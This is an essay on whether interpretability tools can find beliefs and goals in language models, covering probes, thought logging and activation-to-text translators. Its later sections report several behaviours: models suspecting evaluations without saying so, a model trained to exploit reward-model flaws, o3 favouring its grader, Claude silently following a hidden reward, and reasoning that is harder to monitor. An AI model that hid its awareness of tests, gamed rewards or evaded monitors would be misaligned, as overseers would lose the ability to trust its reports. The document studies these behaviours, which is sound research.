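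Leask and colleagues give a simple example of why an autoencoder may merge two features into one. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but describing a blue square then takes two of them. An autoencoder with room for nine can give every combination its own feature, so a blue square takes only one. Since training rewards using few features at a time, it favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

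So one analysis may find a single feature for "Dallas is in Texas" where another finds separate features for a city and a state. This matters for the claim that a belief is a separate internal state, because the number of such states would depend partly on the size of the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task, which works for steering a model but doesn't tell us how many beliefs the model has.

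The network that learned Othello from lists of moves raises a related problem. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues could read the colours of the discs from its activations with non-linear probes but not with linear ones, which detect only directions in the activations. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels from black or white to whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

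| Probe | What it reads from each square | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations also changed which moves the network predicted as legal. Yuan and Søgaard later trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

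"Mine and yours" and "black and white" are compatible accounts of what the network represents. The players take turns, so anyone who knows whose move it is can translate one into the other. But a researcher who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the network did not properly represent the board. Friedman and Duede take the example as a warning to people who probe for truth, since the researchers' labels may not match the distinctions the network uses.

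Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact about which labels are natural. For example, gravity depends on the square of distance, so if a neuron in a network that computes gravity tracked squared distance, we could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of the quantity used in the law. They also found that late in the game, the Othello network often computed the legal moves before the whole board. So even a correct reading of its board representation does not describe everything that produces its moves.

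### Quine and Davidson on interpreting speakers

Philosophers raised this problem about people long before interpretability research. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language from scratch, who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit parts". Quine argued that both translations would fit everything the speakers say and do, if the linguist adjusted the translations of other words to match.

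Donald Davidson extended the problem to belief. If someone points at a hare and says "rabbit", they may have a false belief about the animal, or they may use "rabbit" for hares as well. An interpreter has to settle beliefs and meanings together, and can often offset a change in one with a change in the other. Davidson was not troubled by this, and compared it to recording the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

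In Othello, the two ways of labelling the discs carry the same information once we know whose turn it is, so the comparison works well. It works badly for XOR, because a system that checks for "both" and one that checks for "A only" compute different intermediate results, and no change of scale turns one into the other.

Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. David Lewis's version of the project can also use internal mechanisms, as Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This extra evidence rules out many interpretations that behaviour leaves open, but the work on small networks shows that more than one reading can still fit the internal evidence.

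*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, draws on Quine and Davidson to argue against Chalmers's proposal to log an AI system's attitudes as it works. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit the system equally well, there may be no unique set to recover, and the log will reflect the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

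Rejecting interpretationism helps less than this suggests, because a representationalist who looks for inner states also needs a mapping from activations to contents, and so has to say which mappings count. A more modest option is to record only the attitudes that appear in every acceptable interpretation. For example, two interpreters might disagree about whether a chatbot believes that its user is allergic to nuts or that nuts would make the user ill, but both could record that it believes nuts are unsafe for that user.

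### Ways to narrow the choice

Researchers can limit which mappings they allow, most often to linear ones. This has some justification, because later layers can easily use whatever a linear mapping can extract. When Sutter and colleagues used linear mappings on the task with Juana and Kristi, the match improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained to compare pairs of objects matched the natural algorithm after a simple rotation of its activations, although no grouping of individual neurons matched it.

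Restricting the mappings to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have stored them non-linearly, though in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear representation that had been shown to play a causal role in a pretrained large language model. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also mislead, because some link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher was looking for.

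Another way to choose between readings is to prefer the simplest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it seems arbitrary to dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one extra node, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one description. Simplicity is more useful for ruling out contrived mappings, provided that we count the complexity of both the mapping and the algorithm. A mapping that has to treat every activation pattern as a special case fails Dennett's test of compactness, however short the algorithm is.

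The best test of a reading is whether it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained their mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it mostly failed. It had fitted the training sentences without finding a method that the model applied to names in general. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child works out whether each pair matches, the same method should work for pairs of arrows, but a child who learned the answers in some other way may fail.

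Testing new inputs helps researchers choose between the remaining descriptions only where those descriptions predict different results, and there will always be descriptions that nobody has thought to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also warns that the larger and more complex the set of explanations a researcher considers, the more likely a false one will fit by chance.

### Claims to have found beliefs, and claims to have found none

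Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code would undermine their case that networks have no separate beliefs. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that such a code is too easy to find. If any mapping between an algorithm and a network is allowed, a researcher could match almost any network that gives the right answers to an algorithm with a separate step for every belief, so a match alone is no evidence of belief. Someone who claims to have found beliefs has to show that the network itself could use the mapping, and that the mapping still works on questions that weren't used to find it.

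The same results also weaken claims to have found that a network has no beliefs. A failed search shows only that one kind of mapping failed for one set of labels, and in Othello, changing the labels turned a poor result into an almost perfect one. A successful description without beliefs does not settle the matter either, because a circuit with a genuine intermediate judgement may fit the network as well as one made of shortcuts.

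Some experiments depend much less on the choice of reading. When Jacopin searched for a planned rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, he replaced the network's entire state at the line break, so his negative result is good evidence that the plan was not stored there, linearly or otherwise. Ma and Rui's positive result for Gemma-3-27B also doesn't depend on picking out the right features. It shows that something at the line break helps determine the rhyme, but researchers still have to interpret whether that is a plan.

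## Proposed replacements for belief and goal

If several interpretations can fit one network, part of the problem may be the words researchers use to describe it. People developed "belief" and "goal" for dealing with one another, and several philosophers and researchers have proposed terms that might suit neural networks better. A proposed replacement is worth adopting if it keeps what was useful in the old concept, gives researchers something to measure, and lets them predict something they couldn't predict with the old concept.

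### Attitudes that need no mind

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by David Chalmers, makes the most conservative proposal. Chalmers keeps the basic form of a propositional attitude, because researchers need to know both the proposition and the attitude. If features for "kill" and "humans" are active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents the proposition that a war has broken out, it could believe this, suppose it for the sake of argument or aim to bring it about.

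Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms and expects researchers to engineer more precise ones over time, for what he calls generalised propositional attitudes. Some of these attitudes may have no everyday name, and some may have maps rather than sentences as their content. A system can have them without having a mind. A thermostat has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of the room being at 70. An engineer can therefore describe a language model in these terms without first deciding whether it has a mind.

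Knowing that a system has a generalised attitude isn't very informative, however, if a thermostat can have one too. Chalmers expects AI systems to obey some version of the principle that a system with a goal does what it represents as likely to achieve that goal. But a thermostat, with one goal and one switch, also obeys this principle. To say anything informative about a language model, a researcher would also have to report how widely the principle holds, for example whether a goal that shows up in coding tasks also guides the model in conversation.

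### Thought logging

Chalmers's practical aim is thought logging, in which one system keeps a running record of another's attitudes by reading its computations. His sample log for a chess player has four entries: the goal of winning, the judgement (with 80 per cent confidence) that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Ideally, the log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and identify the mechanism responsible.

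No log could include all of a system's attitudes, because a system that believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, the most significant ones, or those that match a search. The example also shows a weakness in the idea of a lasting belief, since a model might draw one consequence of what it has stored in a single step but need hours of reasoning to reach another. An auditor would want to know the difference, so a useful log should indicate how much computation the model needs to get from a stored fact to a conclusion.

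In 2025 Chalmers found that existing methods could each supply part of such a log:

| Method | What it could contribute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing and editing | Finds and changes a stored fact | Handles one chosen fact at a time |
| Probes | Read whether a chosen proposition holds | Researchers must choose the proposition and know when it is true |
| Sparse autoencoders | List active features that nobody chose in advance | Mostly give concepts rather than propositions |
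| Written reasoning | Comes in sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Is often inaccurate and leaves things out |

Even listing the concepts a model is using requires care in interpreting its features. Researchers gave the label "sycophancy" to a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so the feature may correspond to a trait of the model rather than a concept it is using.

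In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues developed the closest thing to a method for detecting whole propositions. They trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name belonged with which country. Combining the probes' outputs could produce a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy." Chalmers considers this suggestive, but the method can only produce propositions that fit a template the researchers designed.

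Written reasoning may be getting less useful as a log. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Whether networks deal in propositions

Critics of thought logging doubt that propositions are a network's natural units. Propositions may seem natural to people because people talk in sentences, but much human thought isn't obviously propositional. Someone who pictures a picnic table can report "I am imagining a picnic table", but that doesn't show that the mental picture was a proposition.

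Some of the newest tools also produce concepts. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out, as words, the concepts represented in a network's middle layers, using the mathematical relation between small changes at different points in the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For the Dallas question, the list of concepts might include "Texas" and "capital", but it would not include the claim that Dallas is in Texas.

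Chalmers replies that attitudes to propositions can explain a system that is not built around them. Someone could in principle predict everything a chess program does from its code, but would miss why it moved its queen and what it has in common with other programs that play the same way. This is a good defence of explaining systems by their attitudes, but a weaker defence of logging those attitudes. If the network has no units that correspond to propositions, whoever compiles the log must decide how to divide its state into propositions, and two people could divide it differently.

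### Translating activations into text

Since Chalmers wrote, researchers have made progress on tools that turn activations directly into sentences. *LatentQA* introduced a language model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks and found that they matched or beat the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes these training tasks, which include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after the activation.

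An oracle's answer can depend more on the question than on the activation. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted the scores of oracles they had trained by about 10 per cent in either direction. An oracle may also omit something that the activation represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention deception is poor evidence that the model isn't representing it.

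Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders, the paired models from their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, avoid questions altogether. Each pair turns an activation *h* into a description and then back into a reconstruction *ĥ*. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, and measure their success by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

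where *h̄* is the average activation. The fraction is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if they are perfect. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the two models had practised on summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

A description of fewer than 500 tokens preserves most of the variation in an activation. This is relevant to the dispute about propositions because it means that much of what the network represents can be put into words. The remaining 20 to 40 per cent may include things that sentences can't express, or it may be lost because the two models are imperfect. The descriptions don't seem to contain a private code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

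But a language model will write sentences about whatever it receives, so the sentences don't show that the activation was divided into propositions. A researcher could test this by changing a relation in the description while keeping the words, such as by changing "the user is correcting the assistant" to "the assistant is correcting the user". If the reconstruction got much worse, the activation probably contained the relation and not only the two concepts. If it hardly changed, the relation may have come from the model that wrote the description.

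### How far to trust the translations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their descriptions identify states that affect behaviour, again using the couplet about the carrot but with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, so they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the scaled difference between the two to the model's own activation. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but the result is still evidence that a 2026 model also prepares its rhyme at the line break.

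A second experiment rules out the explanation that the edit worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation within the instructions and steered the model with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the situation, and its choice changed accordingly. That is close to what changing a belief should do, although Claude's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

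The descriptions also contain many false statements. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements recurring over several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training. These checks all compare the descriptions with the text the model was reading, so nobody can use them to verify a statement such as "the model suspects a test."

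The researchers therefore checked whether such statements became more common when they should. For each response, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 mentioned being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested changed the share of test-aware responses in the expected direction. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged.

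The percentages are not the model's degree of belief. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning a test by mistake, then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

of responses would count as test-aware even if the model never suspected anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one situation with another. It can also miss cases. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions revealed it, probably because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

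In an audit, sentences can reveal more than a list of concepts. The researchers gave an AI auditor a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes. The natural language autoencoder described the chocolate as an instance of a known flaw in scoring models, which was the explanation the auditor needed. However, the researchers had built the natural language autoencoder from a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about these flaws, so the description may have come from that training as well as from the activations.

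Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Used as thought logs, they can suggest attitudes that no researcher had thought to look for. Chalmers found this ability to be the main thing missing from probes. Each log entry still needs confirmation by another method.

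### Belief as a point in a space of probabilities

In a more technical vocabulary, a "belief state" is a set of probabilities. Suppose that a hidden process produces some data and moves between states that an observer can't see. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the data so far. After each new token, the observer updates it by

new *b*(*s*′) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) P(token, *s*′ | *s*) / P(token),

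where *b*(*s*) is the current probability of state *s*, and P(token, *s*′ | *s*) is the chance that a process in state *s* produces the token and moves to state *s*′.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a keyboard and type only the letters x and o. Ann types x 90 per cent of the time, and Ben types it 30 per cent of the time. After each letter there is a 20 per cent chance that they swap places. An observer who can't see them starts by giving each a 50 per cent chance of being the one typing.

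| Letter seen | Probability that Ann typed it | Probability that Ann types next |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 |
| then o | 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.245) ≈ 0.21 | 0.21 × 0.8 + 0.79 × 0.2 ≈ 0.33 |

With two hidden states, the belief state is a point on a line, with certainty about Ann at one end and certainty about Ben at the other. With three, it is a point in a triangle.

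Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer on the output of a process with three hidden states. They calculated where in the triangle an ideal observer's beliefs would lie after every possible sequence, and the points formed a fractal. They found a linear projection of the network's final activations that closely resembled this fractal, although they had trained the network only to predict the next token. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that researchers have found the same kind of geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

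The everyday concept of belief yields no such prediction. Ramsey and colleagues complained that networks with different weights share nothing that a theory could describe, even when they store the same information. Here the theory specifies what the networks should share before anyone looks inside them, because the shape depends on the process that produces the data, not on the type of network.

A belief state still differs from a belief that something is so. It is a whole set of probabilities, from which one can calculate a degree of belief. In the example, after the first x, the observer is 65 per cent confident that Ann types next. Since the probabilities add up to one, none can change alone. A belief state also includes no desires, and an ideal observer's belief state always fits the evidence, whereas people can believe things against the evidence.

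The most important difference is that a belief state concerns whatever produces the text. If the text comes from a forum for people who think the moon landings were faked, a good predictor should be nearly certain that the next message will say so too, even if it knows that the landings happened. So even a perfect belief state would not show what a language model takes to be true. It would be closer to the network's representation of a character than to a belief that the network or the character holds. Researchers also can't yet calculate the shape to look for in models trained on human writing, because nobody can list the hidden states of whatever produces that writing.

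### Churchland's maps

Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that a better theory would probably displace folk psychology, and he later described what that theory might look like. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Matthew Brown, Blog of the APA, 2026) summarises his account and applies it to language models. For Churchland, a trained network's activations form a map with many dimensions, in which similar things lie close together. A concept is a dense region of the map, and thinking is moving from point to point as one layer transforms the activations of another.

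In Brown's example, a network learns to classify faces as male or female. Typical male and female faces form two regions, with exaggerated faces at the extremes and ambiguous ones near the border. If part of a face is hidden, the network can still place it in the right region. Churchland calls this vector completion and regards it as a basic form of inference. By the same reasoning, a language model has a map of the patterns in human writing. Because people write about the world, the map should also capture something about the world, though only at second hand.

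Churchland's account keeps concepts, knowledge and inference but no longer treats sentences as their basic form. Researchers can test it by measuring distances between activations. It predicts, for example, that a network will confuse things whose activations are close together, and will treat a damaged input as the nearest typical case. The everyday concept of belief doesn't predict which mistakes a believer will make. Activations in networks with different numbers of neurons can't coincide, but the account still lets researchers compare these networks by checking whether the things that are close together in one are close together in the other.

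Brown thinks that people who deny that language models reason often rely on folk psychology, which treats reasoning as an orderly sequence of sentences. If Churchland is right, reasoning is just the transformation of vectors. But every neural network transforms vectors, even one with random weights that does nothing useful. To distinguish reasoning from other transformations, we have to say which ones lead from accurate representations to accurate conclusions, and it is hard to describe that accuracy without mentioning what is true.

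Similarity also isn't enough to identify what a network accepts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are about the same two places and could lie close together on a map of topics. Bürger and colleagues found a direction that separates true statements from false ones, so Churchland's map can represent the distinction. But they found it by labelling sentences as true or false. Churchland's account therefore describes how a network might store and use what it knows, while researchers still use propositions to state what it knows.

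### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. It treats interpretability as a communication problem and proposes inventing words to solve it. A new word could name a human concept that people want to teach a model, or a machine concept that people need to learn. Each word should be general enough to use in many contexts but precise enough to be informative. The paper demonstrates the idea with one new word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes them more varied.

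In follow-up experiments, Hewitt and other researchers added words to a model by training only the vector for each new word. They then asked the model what a word meant, and tested the answer by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. If the definition affected the responses in the same way as the word did, it was probably a good one. Some definitions included words that people would see as unrelated to the new word, but that affected the model in similar ways.

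This test resembles the round trip in a natural language autoencoder, because both check a description by what the machine can do with it. It also gives the premise some support, since a person reading the odd definitions would not have predicted their effect. But the first demonstrations don't support it much, because length and variety are ordinary human concepts. The new words made them easier to control without revealing anything that existing words couldn't describe. The Othello research also gives a reason not to invent words too soon. Researchers who probed for black and white discs needed a different distinction, which the existing words "mine" and "yours" could describe.

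New words for a model's concepts would make its beliefs and goals easier to state, but would not replace the terms "belief" and "goal", which name attitudes rather than concepts. Suppose researchers discovered a property of computer programs that matters to a model and has no human name, and called it "vask". They would still want to know whether the model believes that a program is vask, or is trying to make it so.

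### Doubts about human-like concepts

Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng object more broadly to the human-like assumptions behind research on language models, including the assumptions that models must reason in natural language and that tests designed for people are suitable for models. Their objections are good reasons for care, but someone can reject both assumptions and still say that a model believes that Austin is the capital of Texas. The objections count mainly against what people infer from the word "believes", for example that a model that passes a medical exam has a doctor's other abilities.

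In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) look for human-centred assumptions in theories of meaning. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank can show her every calculation, but she still can't see what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. With different training data, the same program might have assessed people's politics instead.

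Cappelen and Dever conclude that what an AI system represents depends partly on its history and surroundings, as many philosophers think is true of people. But they argue that existing theories of this kind fit only humans and need to be generalised. On this view, a thought log based on activations alone would be incomplete. Chalmers agrees that a log may need to include facts about the environment. He suggests that it could instead use descriptions that depend less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" rather than "water".

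In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly (2026) argues that none of the three usual accounts of language models describes them properly. The first treats a model as a predictor of sequences. Kelly objects, much as Millière and Buckner do, that this describes what training rewarded and not what it produced. The second treats a model as a collection of circuits. Researchers identified 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that the small model GPT-2 uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. But a complete list of such circuits wouldn't explain the whole model, just as a parts list doesn't explain an engine. The third treats a model as something like a thinker. Kelly objects that this account isn't grounded in mechanism and doesn't easily explain why a model's abilities can vanish when someone rephrases a task.

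Kelly would instead call language models systems of representational compression. Training preserves patterns that recur across many texts, but not the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. A model can therefore produce an apparent reference to evidence that doesn't lead back to any. This is a useful prediction that doesn't follow from saying only that models have beliefs. But it applies best to what a model learned in training. When a chatbot leaves out walnuts because of something its user said, the message is still in the conversation, so researchers can trace the conclusion to it.

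Kelly's criticism of the third account is also less damaging to work that combines behaviour with interventions. Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 increasingly sided with its grader describes the whole system and predicts what it will do when its information changes. Nobody has found how this tendency arises inside the network, and "representational compression" doesn't explain it either.

### Replacements and supplements

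| Proposal | What it keeps | What researchers can measure | What it predicts that "belief" and "goal" do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised attitudes | An attitude towards some content | Whatever existing methods can detect | Little until researchers define the new categories |
| Activation-to-text tools | Everyday sentences about what a model suspects or plans | How well a description reconstructs an activation | How editing a description will change the output |
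| Belief states | Degrees of belief | The geometry of activations | The shape that networks trained on a known process will share |
| Churchland's maps | Concepts, knowledge and inference | Distances between activations | Which things a network will confuse |
| New words | The practice of naming concepts | Responses to prompts that contain the word | How the word will affect new responses |
| Representational compression | Representation without its links to evidence | Whether a statement leads back to a source | Convincing references that lead nowhere |

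Two of these proposals could replace part of the old vocabulary. Generalised attitudes are meant to replace belief and desire, but so far they are mostly a plan for finding better categories. Belief states already replace "belief" where researchers know the process that generated the data, because they allow exact predictions about the network. Neither can yet replace "belief" when an auditor asks what a language model believes about its user.

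The other proposals add to the vocabulary of belief and goal without replacing it. Churchland's maps and Kelly's compression describe how networks store information, and new words let people say more about it. Activation-to-text tools depend most on the old vocabulary, because the models that write the descriptions learned from human text and so write about suspicions and plans. Their choice of words is weak evidence that these concepts suit neural networks. Better evidence comes from experiments in which editing the words changes what the model being described does.

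The proposals also address belief much more than goals. Belief states, maps and compression all concern how a network represents things, not what it is trying to achieve. Only Chalmers tries to generalise the concept of a goal, and he keeps the word. Researchers describing o3's tendency to please its grader still have no better term than "goal".
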